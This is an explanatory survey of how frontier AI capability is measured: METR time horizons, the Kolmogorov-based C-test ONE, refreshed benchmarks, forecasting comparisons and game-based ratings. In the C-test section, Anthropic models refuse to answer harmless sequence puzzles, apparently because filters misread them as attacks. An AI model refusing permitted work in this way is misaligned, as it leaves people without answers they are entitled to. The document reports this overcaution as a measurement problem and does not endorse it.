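80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 1.19 hours, or 71 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
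| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 120 hours | 20% |

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are near GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

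METR's fit for each AI model uses only that model's results and the human times, so it doesn't need hundreds of other models for calibration. Testing a new model also cannot change the scores of older ones, whereas in the Epoch Capabilities Index it can. A 100-hour task has a difficulty even if every model fails it, and those failures count as evidence about the models like any other result.

### Running out of long tasks

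This only works if the suite has enough tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change made recent estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Costa's comparison of the two versions suggests that the change also stretched the scale.

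The improvement lasted only a few weeks. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In early March, after METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, its estimate for the model was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the specific number literally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes even the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

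No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and in the worked example the agent still has a 37% chance of success at that length. The suite therefore has few tasks that such an agent would usually fail, so the right-hand side of the agent's curve depends mostly on the assumption that the curve is logistic.

In one experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallow, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper. The change also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

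Other reasonable choices also matter most for the models near the end of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other plausible curves | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, small for most others |
| No human time above 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for errors in human times | about 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible |

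Most of these results stay within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these changes. Choosing different tasks of the same general kind could often double or halve an estimate.

Opus 4.6's result drops on private tasks almost entirely because this excludes a handful of public machine learning tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. About 15% of the suite is public, so the drop could suggest contamination. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorized answers. Opus 4.6 also seems unusually good at this type of task. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

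### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When it has no usable human time for a task, often because nobody finished, it relies on an estimate instead. About 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. They matter most for the 31 longest tasks, since METR had measured times for only 5 of them.

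Because human times are recorded with random error, the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high, just as the items that look most discriminating in an adaptive test often look that way by chance. This makes models whose horizons are near the length of the suite's longest tasks look more capable than they are, which is why METR's correction lowers those horizons.

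METR averages only the successful human attempts, which causes an error in the opposite direction. When someone gives up after ten hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The trend is much more robust than the individual horizons. In the same analysis, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if it affected all tasks equally, it would move every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the ratios between them unchanged. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared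 with the rest and could distort the trend.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

Even perfect human times would be useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They gave each task its own difficulty for AI, θ, and estimated how it depends on human time:

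ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + deviation

Here α is the model's ability. The deviation accounts for tasks, or families of similar tasks, that are easier or harder than their length suggests. METR's formula assumes f is a straight line, so every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well, and that f, the curve relating the two, is close to a straight line over most of the range. But the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

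The analysis also shows a limit of any difficulty scale that comes from outside the tested models. METR can say in advance that a task takes people 200 hours, but until some models start to solve tasks of that length, nobody can check whether it is as much harder for models than a 20-hour task as the straight line implies. The relationship could have another flat stretch at those lengths, or a steep one.

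### The cost of longer tasks

METR released an update in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out METR's position that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

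METR has thus raised the ceiling, but the same figures show that it will be hard to keep raising it. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year. The suite will then need tasks of ten work weeks by late 2027 just to match those models, and longer ones to find out where they fail.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at each of 50 40-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work by specialists. If the tasks were ten times as long, the attempts would take about 40 years. Some attempts will fail and give no completion time. Estimating completion times takes much less work but is far less accurate.

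METR also can't build long tasks by stringing short ones together. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A real long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Testing one model on the 1.1 suite took at least one to two weeks. It required around 1,000 runs, and reviewers had to check some of them for cheating.

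Automatic grading also restricts the choice of tasks, because it favors those with clear criteria for success. METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task can evidently be hard for AI for reasons that have little to do with its length.

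Finally, human time cannot grade a task that no person can do. C-test ONE is an attempt to get past that limit.

### Kolmogorov and Levin complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the computer, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, because a short program with a loop can print them. A million random letters have high complexity, because any program that prints them has to contain almost all of them. There is no general method for calculating K, because a shorter program may still be running, and we can't always know whether it will ever print the text and stop.

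Leonid Levin's version, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) }

If the best program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, Kt is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Someone who has only the text could find such a program by trying all possible programs and gradually raising the number of steps each is allowed to run. This search takes up to about 2²⁰ × 1,024 = 2³⁰ steps, or roughly a billion. Kt is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so each extra bit doubles the work. Unlike K, Kt is computable in principle.

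Kt therefore measures how hard it is to discover a rule from its results. It depends on the problem and on the computer U, but not on whether anyone has solved the problem. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used it in 1998 for the original C-test, which asked people to continue series of letters. The programs ran on a very simple computer with no built-in information about the world, so the items had to be abstract patterns.

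*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces this computer with a language model. The programs are descriptions in English, and running one means giving it to the model and reading its output. A description counts as short if the model assigns high probability to its wording. Each token (a word or part of a word) adds −log₂ of its probability to the length, so a token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits.

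The test shows the first terms of a sequence and asks for the next ones. Its measure of difficulty is

Kt(s | t) = min { c(p | t) + log₂ τ : M(p, t) = s }

where t stands for the terms shown, s for the right continuation, M for the language model, and τ for the number of tokens it uses. The cost of the description, c(p | t), is calculated after the model has read the terms shown, so a hint only has to supply what they leave out.

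### How C-test ONE builds an item

The process has four stages before any model takes the test:

1. **Generation.** Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gets a theme, a number of facts to recall and a number of operations to apply. It writes a rule and the sequence that follows from it.
2. **Validation.** Gemini follows the rule again from scratch, several times. If the results don't agree consistently, the process drops the item.
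3. **Check for rival continuations.** Gemini writes other rules that fit the terms shown but then continue differently, and the program adds simple ones, such as repeating the terms from the start. Every rival must cost more than the cheapest known rule for the real sequence, by a margin equal to the cost of adding an exception. If one doesn't, the program shows more terms and checks again.
4. **Certification.** A reference model reads the terms shown together with a hint and tries to continue the sequence. The cheapest hint that works gives the item's Kt.

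The test needs the third stage because short sequences are often ambiguous. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so the test would reject this item.

One of the accepted items alternates between the three Michelin star ratings, the five basic tastes and the days of the week. Under the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and is free for anyone to download, the shortest rule for the whole sequence has a description length of 131.5 bits. The required margin is 20.6 bits, so every competing rule must be longer than 152.1 bits. With five terms shown, a rule that just repeats them takes 138.9 bits, which is below that threshold. With 13 terms shown, the shortest competing rule takes 165 bits, so the item passes.

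Those 13 terms include only four of the five tastes. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after naming the fourth, and it did the same with the hint "basic tastes". The hint "5 basic tastes" worked. That hint contributes 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens the model used contribute 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits.

The models taking the test see the 13 terms but not the hint, and they have to get the next five terms right. In 36 attempts by 12 models, 14 answers were correct. The most common mistake was to leave out umami, the fifth taste.

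Qwen3-14B can grade items that much stronger models fail because it only has to follow a hint, while they have to discover the rule. The generators in the previous section use the same asymmetry when they choose the answer first, but their difficulty settings have no common unit across different kinds of puzzle.

### Results with 12 models

Of 151 items, 107 passed validation, 71 of those also passed the check for rivals, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Across these 51 items, Kt had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the average success rate of the 12 models (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). Kt did not use any of the 12 models' answers, so this correlation is good evidence that it tracks difficulty.

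A model's ability is the difficulty at which a fitted logistic curve predicts a 50% success rate. These abilities correlated at 0.87 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the ten models that appear in both. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had an ability of about 160 bits. Its fitted success rate falls below one-third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits the "supra-intelligence window".

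That window contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 27% of its attempts at them and solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few items, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so the window may not begin at 190 bits. Each of the six strongest models failed the same seven items on most attempts.

The test also couldn't yet measure a much stronger model precisely. Suppose a future model has an ability of 285 bits, in the middle of the window, and its curve is as steep as GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the ten hard items are spread evenly, the standard error of its ability estimate would be about 30 bits, which is more than the 20 bits between GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hundred hard items would reduce the standard error to about 10 bits. At the current rate of one hard item per 15 generated, that would require generating about 1,500 items, which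 is far more practical than timing specialists for years.

Refusals make the results at the top harder to interpret. Anthropic's models often refused to answer, including on eight of the ten hardest items, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified cryptic sequences as attacks. The study therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which seems to have written about two-fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Excluding the remaining missing answers, instead of counting them as failures, leaves the overall correlation at −0.79.

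### Dependence on the reference model

Kt is always relative to a particular computer, which here is a language model with its own gaps in knowledge. Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with the smaller Qwen3-8B and with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which is about as large as Qwen3-14B.

| Reference model | Certified items | Correlation of Kt with success | Hardest item (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
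| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 |

The three versions rank the 12 models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and the fitted lines pass close to the origin. The choice of reference model therefore seems to change mainly the unit, like converting miles to kilometers. However, the two weakest models, whose abilities are near zero in all three versions, contribute to this fit. Without them, the correlations are still at least 0.94, but the zero point is much less certain.

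The difficulties of individual items agree much less well across models. One item has a difficulty of 11 bits under Qwen3-14B and 84 bits under Phi-4-reasoning, while another has 97 bits and 12 bits. The item about tastes rises from 41.8 to 74.9 bits under Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning could not certify it. These differences partly average out over a whole test, but they matter a lot in a range with only ten items.

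Each value is also only an upper limit, because the search may have missed a shorter hint. An item rated at 380 bits could be much easier than that. When Qwen3-8B was the reference model, the larger models still solved most of the items rated hardest, which suggests that a high value can reflect the reference model's weakness more than the item's difficulty. The same could happen at the top of Qwen3-14B's scale as models improve.

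Because Qwen3-14B can be downloaded, researchers can use the same copy to grade new items years from now, without retesting old models. They can also replace leaked items with little effort, although developers could still train on the published generator.

### Simpler measures and other kinds of task

Several simpler measures predict success almost as well as Kt:

| Measure, under Qwen3-14B | Rank correlation with success |
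|---|---|
| Kt, cheapest hint plus running time | −0.79 |
| Cheapest hint alone | −0.78 |
| Cheapest rule for the whole sequence | −0.69 |
| Number of characters in the original rule | −0.68 |
| Cost of the terms shown | −0.68 |

Running time distinguishes Levin's measure from Kolmogorov's but makes almost no difference here, since even a million tokens would add only 20 bits. Hernández-Orallo keeps it in the measure for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more when models need very long reasoning.

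Counting the characters in the original rule takes no reference model, and it does surprisingly well on this battery. But it works only for items that have already passed the other checks, and it did much worse with the two other reference models. On the harder half of the items, which matters most, its correlation with the success of the six strongest models was −0.31, compared with −0.48 for Kt. Even −0.48 is modest, so both measures are less reliable at the top of the scale than the overall figures suggest.

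Every item so far is a sequence, in English and mostly about Western culture. The correlation with Epoch AI's index suggests that continuing sequences has something in common with broader capability, but ten models are too few to establish that this will last, especially if developers start training on such puzzles. A gain of 20 bits corresponds to about a million times more search effort, but nobody knows what it means for writing software or doing research. A time horizon is easier to interpret, despite its errors. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games and other tasks in which a model has to act. The program would then be a solution to the task instead of a description of a pattern.

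## Tests refreshed with new or adversarial questions

When programs cannot generate the questions, test developers can use material published after a model's training cutoff, have people write questions that current models get wrong, or ask about future events. These methods keep changing the questions, so an unchanged model can get a different score.

### Questions newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorized a problem that first appeared after its training data ended. Early evidence that this matters came from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoff, and they were more likely to solve an older problem if it appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub.

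White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) built *LiveBench*, a broader test based on recent material, including math competitions, news articles, research abstracts and datasets. It had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, all with objectively checkable answers. They loosely aimed for top models to score 30–70% on each task. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test would turn over in about six months. The newest questions would stay private for a month.

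The new questions soon stopped clearly separating the leading models. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 64.7%, and the fifth-ranked model was 8.7 points behind. By early 2026, according to Aigazine, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.2%, and the fifth-ranked model was only 2.4 points behind. If the scores are simple percentages of 1,000 questions, that gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The leaders' tie at about 79% in Akhtar and colleagues' study is consistent with this narrowing.

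The real improvement was probably larger than the rise from 64.7% to 76.2%, because the maintainers remove tasks that have become easy, which lowers the scores of current models.

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, records the contest date of every problem, so evaluators can limit a test to problems from after the model's training cutoff. It has no fixed refresh interval, and systems-analysis.ru lists release_v6 as still the latest public set in July 2026.

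Without new releases, the usable part of such a set shrinks with each generation of models. Suppose 1,000 problems are spread evenly over two years. If a model's training data end six months before the last problem, 250 problems are new to it, and a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.5 points. With a cutoff one month before the last problem, about 42 are new and the standard error is 6.2 points. No problems are new to a model whose training data extend past the last one. A fair comparison of two models can use only the problems that are new to both.

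### New wording, familiar problem

Checking the dates of test questions does not help if the training data already contain the same problem in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They looked for such duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3, searching all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total.

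A program first turned every text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and found the training texts most similar to each test question. For two programming benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash then judged up to 100 close matches per question from each training dataset, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the matches Flash flagged.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries. Ordinary filters, which look for matching strings of text, miss most of these duplicates. Seven filtering methods together removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates, and the five that suit Codeforces removed 11% of its duplicates.

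The Codeforces figure is less certain than the one for MBPP. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted as duplicates up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labeled as different. Even if the recheck reduced this to 1%, checking 100 unrelated matches would produce at least one false duplicate 63% of the time. Counting only the closest match lowers the Codeforces figure from 76% to 28%. The figure could also be too low, because the search skipped 99% of the pretraining text, which probably contains more duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, so a few false ones would make little difference.

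To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies or reworded versions of half of each benchmark. The table shows the model's accuracy on the other half and on a related test. Ranges cover different ways of rewording.

| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After reworded versions | Related test, before → after reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
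| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model's score rose about 20 points on questions left out of its training, as much as on those included. Its score on the related mystery test did not change, which suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR, but this is weak evidence because its score on that test was close to chance throughout. The MBPP gain looks more like ordinary learning, since training on the reworded problems also raised the score on a different programming test by 12 points. Training on reworded questions did not help on ZebraLogic, but Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of that test word for word, an error its developers have since fixed.

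In a second experiment, the researchers mixed 500 reworded MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR they had not practiced than the same models trained without the reworded questions. The researchers call this a realistic amount because each practiced question had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, which is their estimate of the natural rate for MBPP. But the MuSR questions made up 5% of the training data, and the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the result shows that the effect can be this large but not that it usually is.

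Rewording questions may therefore offer little protection, and sometimes even new questions don't help. Models that had practiced on half of MuSR would probably have kept much of their advantage on new MuSR questions. The same could happen with LiveBench's typo-correction task, which uses new abstracts but keeps the same instructions. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks continuously and also reporting the model's score on a related test where it performs well above chance. If only the main score rises, the model may just have practiced the format.

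### Questions written to defeat a model

Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020 and the industry group MLCommons later took over, looks for questions that current models get wrong. It works in rounds:

1. A person writes a question and its right answer while connected to a live model.
2. The model answers immediately.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check the question and the answer.
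4. Confirmed failures go into the dataset. A stronger model, often trained on them, becomes the target of the next round.

The refresh interval depends on when a new target model is ready. Adversarial NLI, an early adversarial dataset, tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage. Its questions were collected in three rounds, each against a stronger target model. Those models were far weaker than today's, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still biased against whichever model serves as the target.

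Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Models A and B are equally able and each solve 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Model C is weaker and solves 80% and 40%. People write questions for A and keep only those it fails, of which 87.5% are hard. If the models' failures are otherwise independent, the scores are:

| Model | All questions | Questions that A failed |
|---|---|---|
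| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 69% |
| C | 60% | 45% |

A comes last because the questions were selected from those it failed, even though it is as good as B and better than C. The selected questions still rank B and C correctly, but a model from A's family would probably share some of A's failures and also score too low. If A's failures were partly bad luck, A would do better on a second attempt.

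Testers can avoid this bias by keeping the questions that the target model answered correctly. They can also collect failures from several unrelated models, or leave the target out of the ranking. LiveBench has a milder form of this bias because it replaces its easiest tasks, which removes questions that the current leading models do well on.

Adversarial selection also collects faulty questions. Suppose 2% of the questions people write have a wrong answer key, and the target model is always marked wrong on them. If it fails 10% of the sound questions, about 17% of its recorded failures come from faulty questions. If a stronger target fails only 2% of the sound questions, that share rises to about half. As models improve, checking the questions therefore matters more, and fewer people are able to do it.

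### Questions about the future

Forecasting questions have no answers yet when the test takes place, so none can leak. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its main tournament for AI systems every four months and a smaller one every two weeks, according to its *FutureEval*. In spring 2026, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

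For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, and those of the ten Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

score = 100 · ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages over all question types.

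| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the Pros and the bots fell from 20 points to 0.26 in roughly a year. Comparing the bots with the Pros helps adjust for difficulty, because a hard set of questions lowers both teams' scores and much of the effect cancels out. This works as long as the Pros' skill stays about the same from season to season, even if they are no better than the bots.

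The improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance, but the test can't show whether bots or Pros are ahead now. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a 95% interval from about −6.5 to 6. If scores varied between questions as much as they did in the spring tournament, a one-point gap would need about 1,300 shared questions to reach the usual 95% threshold. Scored individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

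Ranking the bots is hard for the same reason. Metaculus runs its own bots with nearly identical prompts, so differences between them mostly reflect the underlying models. In spring 2026 the best of these, which used GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points against the others (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). The one using the much older o3 averaged 8.5 (5.2 to 11.7). The newer model seems to have added only a few points, so better research and better ways of combining forecasts probably account for much of the bots' progress against the Pros.

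Waiting for outcomes makes forecasting tests slow. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids the wait by asking questions as of a past date and giving agents an archive to research them in. This brings back the risk of leaks, since the answers already exist and may be in a newer model's training data.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a forecasting test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. It now includes 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from data series such as stock prices.

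The basic measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Even a perfect forecaster doesn't average zero, because some events are uncertain. If an event has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

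adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

For questions from prediction platforms, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market puts an event at 90%, a forecaster puts it at 80%, and it happens. The market scores 0.01 and the forecaster 0.04, which is 0.03 worse. On another question, the market is at 40%, the forecaster is at 50%, and the event also happens. The forecaster scores 0.25 and the market 0.36, so after adjusting for difficulty, this forecast counts as the better of the two because it beat the market by 0.11. For questions from data series, a statistical model estimates difficulty from all the forecasters' results.

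This adjustment assumes that beating the market is equally hard on every question, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that it is easier on questions where the market does worse. When the market's score is one unit worse, the average forecaster's is only about two-thirds of a unit worse, so a harder set of questions makes most forecasters look better than they are. The effect on the superforecasters' result was negligible.

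### When the human anchor stops working

Superforecasters last took the test in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, which joined in 2025, answered none of the same questions. The comparison depended entirely on other models that linked the two sets of questions. By contrast, Metaculus's Pros answer new questions alongside the bots each season.

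In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the systems were competing with a two-year-old snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable. Metaculus's fresh comparison agrees with the ForecastBench result, which makes rough parity more believable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

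Even the published score of the 2024 forecasts has not stayed fixed. In March 2026 ForecastBench switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 · (1 − √Brier score). The index uses the adjusted score, which includes the average difficulty of all questions so far. Dominus shows what happened on questions from prediction platforms when that average changed:

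| | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters' index worsened by 4.7 points even though they made no new forecasts. Everyone's index on a given day uses the same average, so this doesn't distort that day's ranking. But comparing an AI system's index from August with the superforecasters' index from April would be a mistake.

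Market prices also give models a shortcut, because they are already good estimates of outcomes that aren't yet known. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. In Dominus's analysis, ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw prices, so the comparison with them is still fair in that respect, but much of a high score may come from the market.

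The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. If superforecasters answer the same questions as current models, the two can be compared directly instead of through a long chain of links. But if the superforecasters work in teams this time, as Good Judgment would prefer, or get help from AI, their scores may improve for reasons unrelated to the questions. The new round would still provide a baseline for current models, but that baseline would not be equivalent to the 2024 one.

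## Ranking models by playing them against each other

Contests between models don't need an answer key. Two models play a game or answer the same request, and the rules of the game or a judge decide which did better. There is no maximum score because the difficulty comes from the opponents, which also improve, so a better model can still beat the current leader.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

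The usual way to turn wins into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each player a strength λ, and

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

This is Rasch's formula with an opponent in place of the item. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put strength on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 · log₁₀ λ plus a constant. The formula becomes

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a draw counts as half a win.

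| Rating lead | Expected score | Standard error of the lead after 1,000 games without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11 |
| 200 | 76% | 13 |
| 400 | 91% | 19 |
| 800 | 99% | 55 |

Games between models, like test items, are most informative when either outcome is equally likely. If two models are 800 Elo points apart, the stronger one has a 37% chance of winning 100 games in a row, which would make its estimated lead infinite. Having each model play 500 games against an opponent rated halfway between them, instead of 1,000 games against each other, reduces the standard error of the estimated gap from 55 points to 38.

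Traditional Elo ratings change after every game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected score)

With K = 16, a favorite that is 200 points ahead gains 4 points for a win and loses 12 for a defeat. Updating ratings after each game suits people, whose strength changes over time, but a fixed model's strength stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit all the results at once. LMSYS, the research group that started the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, switched to this approach in *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

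### Agent Island

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, had language models play a game inspired by the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven randomly chosen models with anonymous names. Five rounds eliminate one player each:

1. Every remaining player picks another for a private exchange of messages.
2. Every remaining player makes a pitch to the whole group for staying in.
3. They vote in secret, and the player with the most votes is out.
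4. All seven players update their notes on the game.

The last two players then make a final pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player who survives by betraying others may therefore lose at the end.

The rating method, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry to games with more than two players:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of all seven players' λ)

Murphy fitted it with a prior that gives every model an average skill of 1 before its first game. In 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 was clearly the strongest. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected by chance. Its estimated skill was 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), and the next highest were GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. GPT-5.5 is almost certainly better at the game than GPT-5.2, but the probability that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5.3-codex is only 66%.

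GPT-5.5's clear lead shows that the game could still separate the best model from the rest, and its win rate of 45% leaves room for stronger ones. But that room is limited if the opponents stay the same. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, a model with a skill of 54 would win 90% of its games, and one with a skill of 594 would win 99%. The pool therefore needs new strong players. Murphy also removed some models that kept losing, which makes the remaining pool harder. He acknowledges that the benchmark could saturate if new models stop getting better at the game, because the leaders would then just trade wins.

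The claim that the game resists contamination is plausible, but it rests on the game's design rather than on an experiment. The game has no answers to memorize, and opponents react to what a player does. However, Murphy published the game logs, including private messages and the reasons for votes. A developer could train a model on these logs or have it practice the game, just as developers can train on a puzzle generator.

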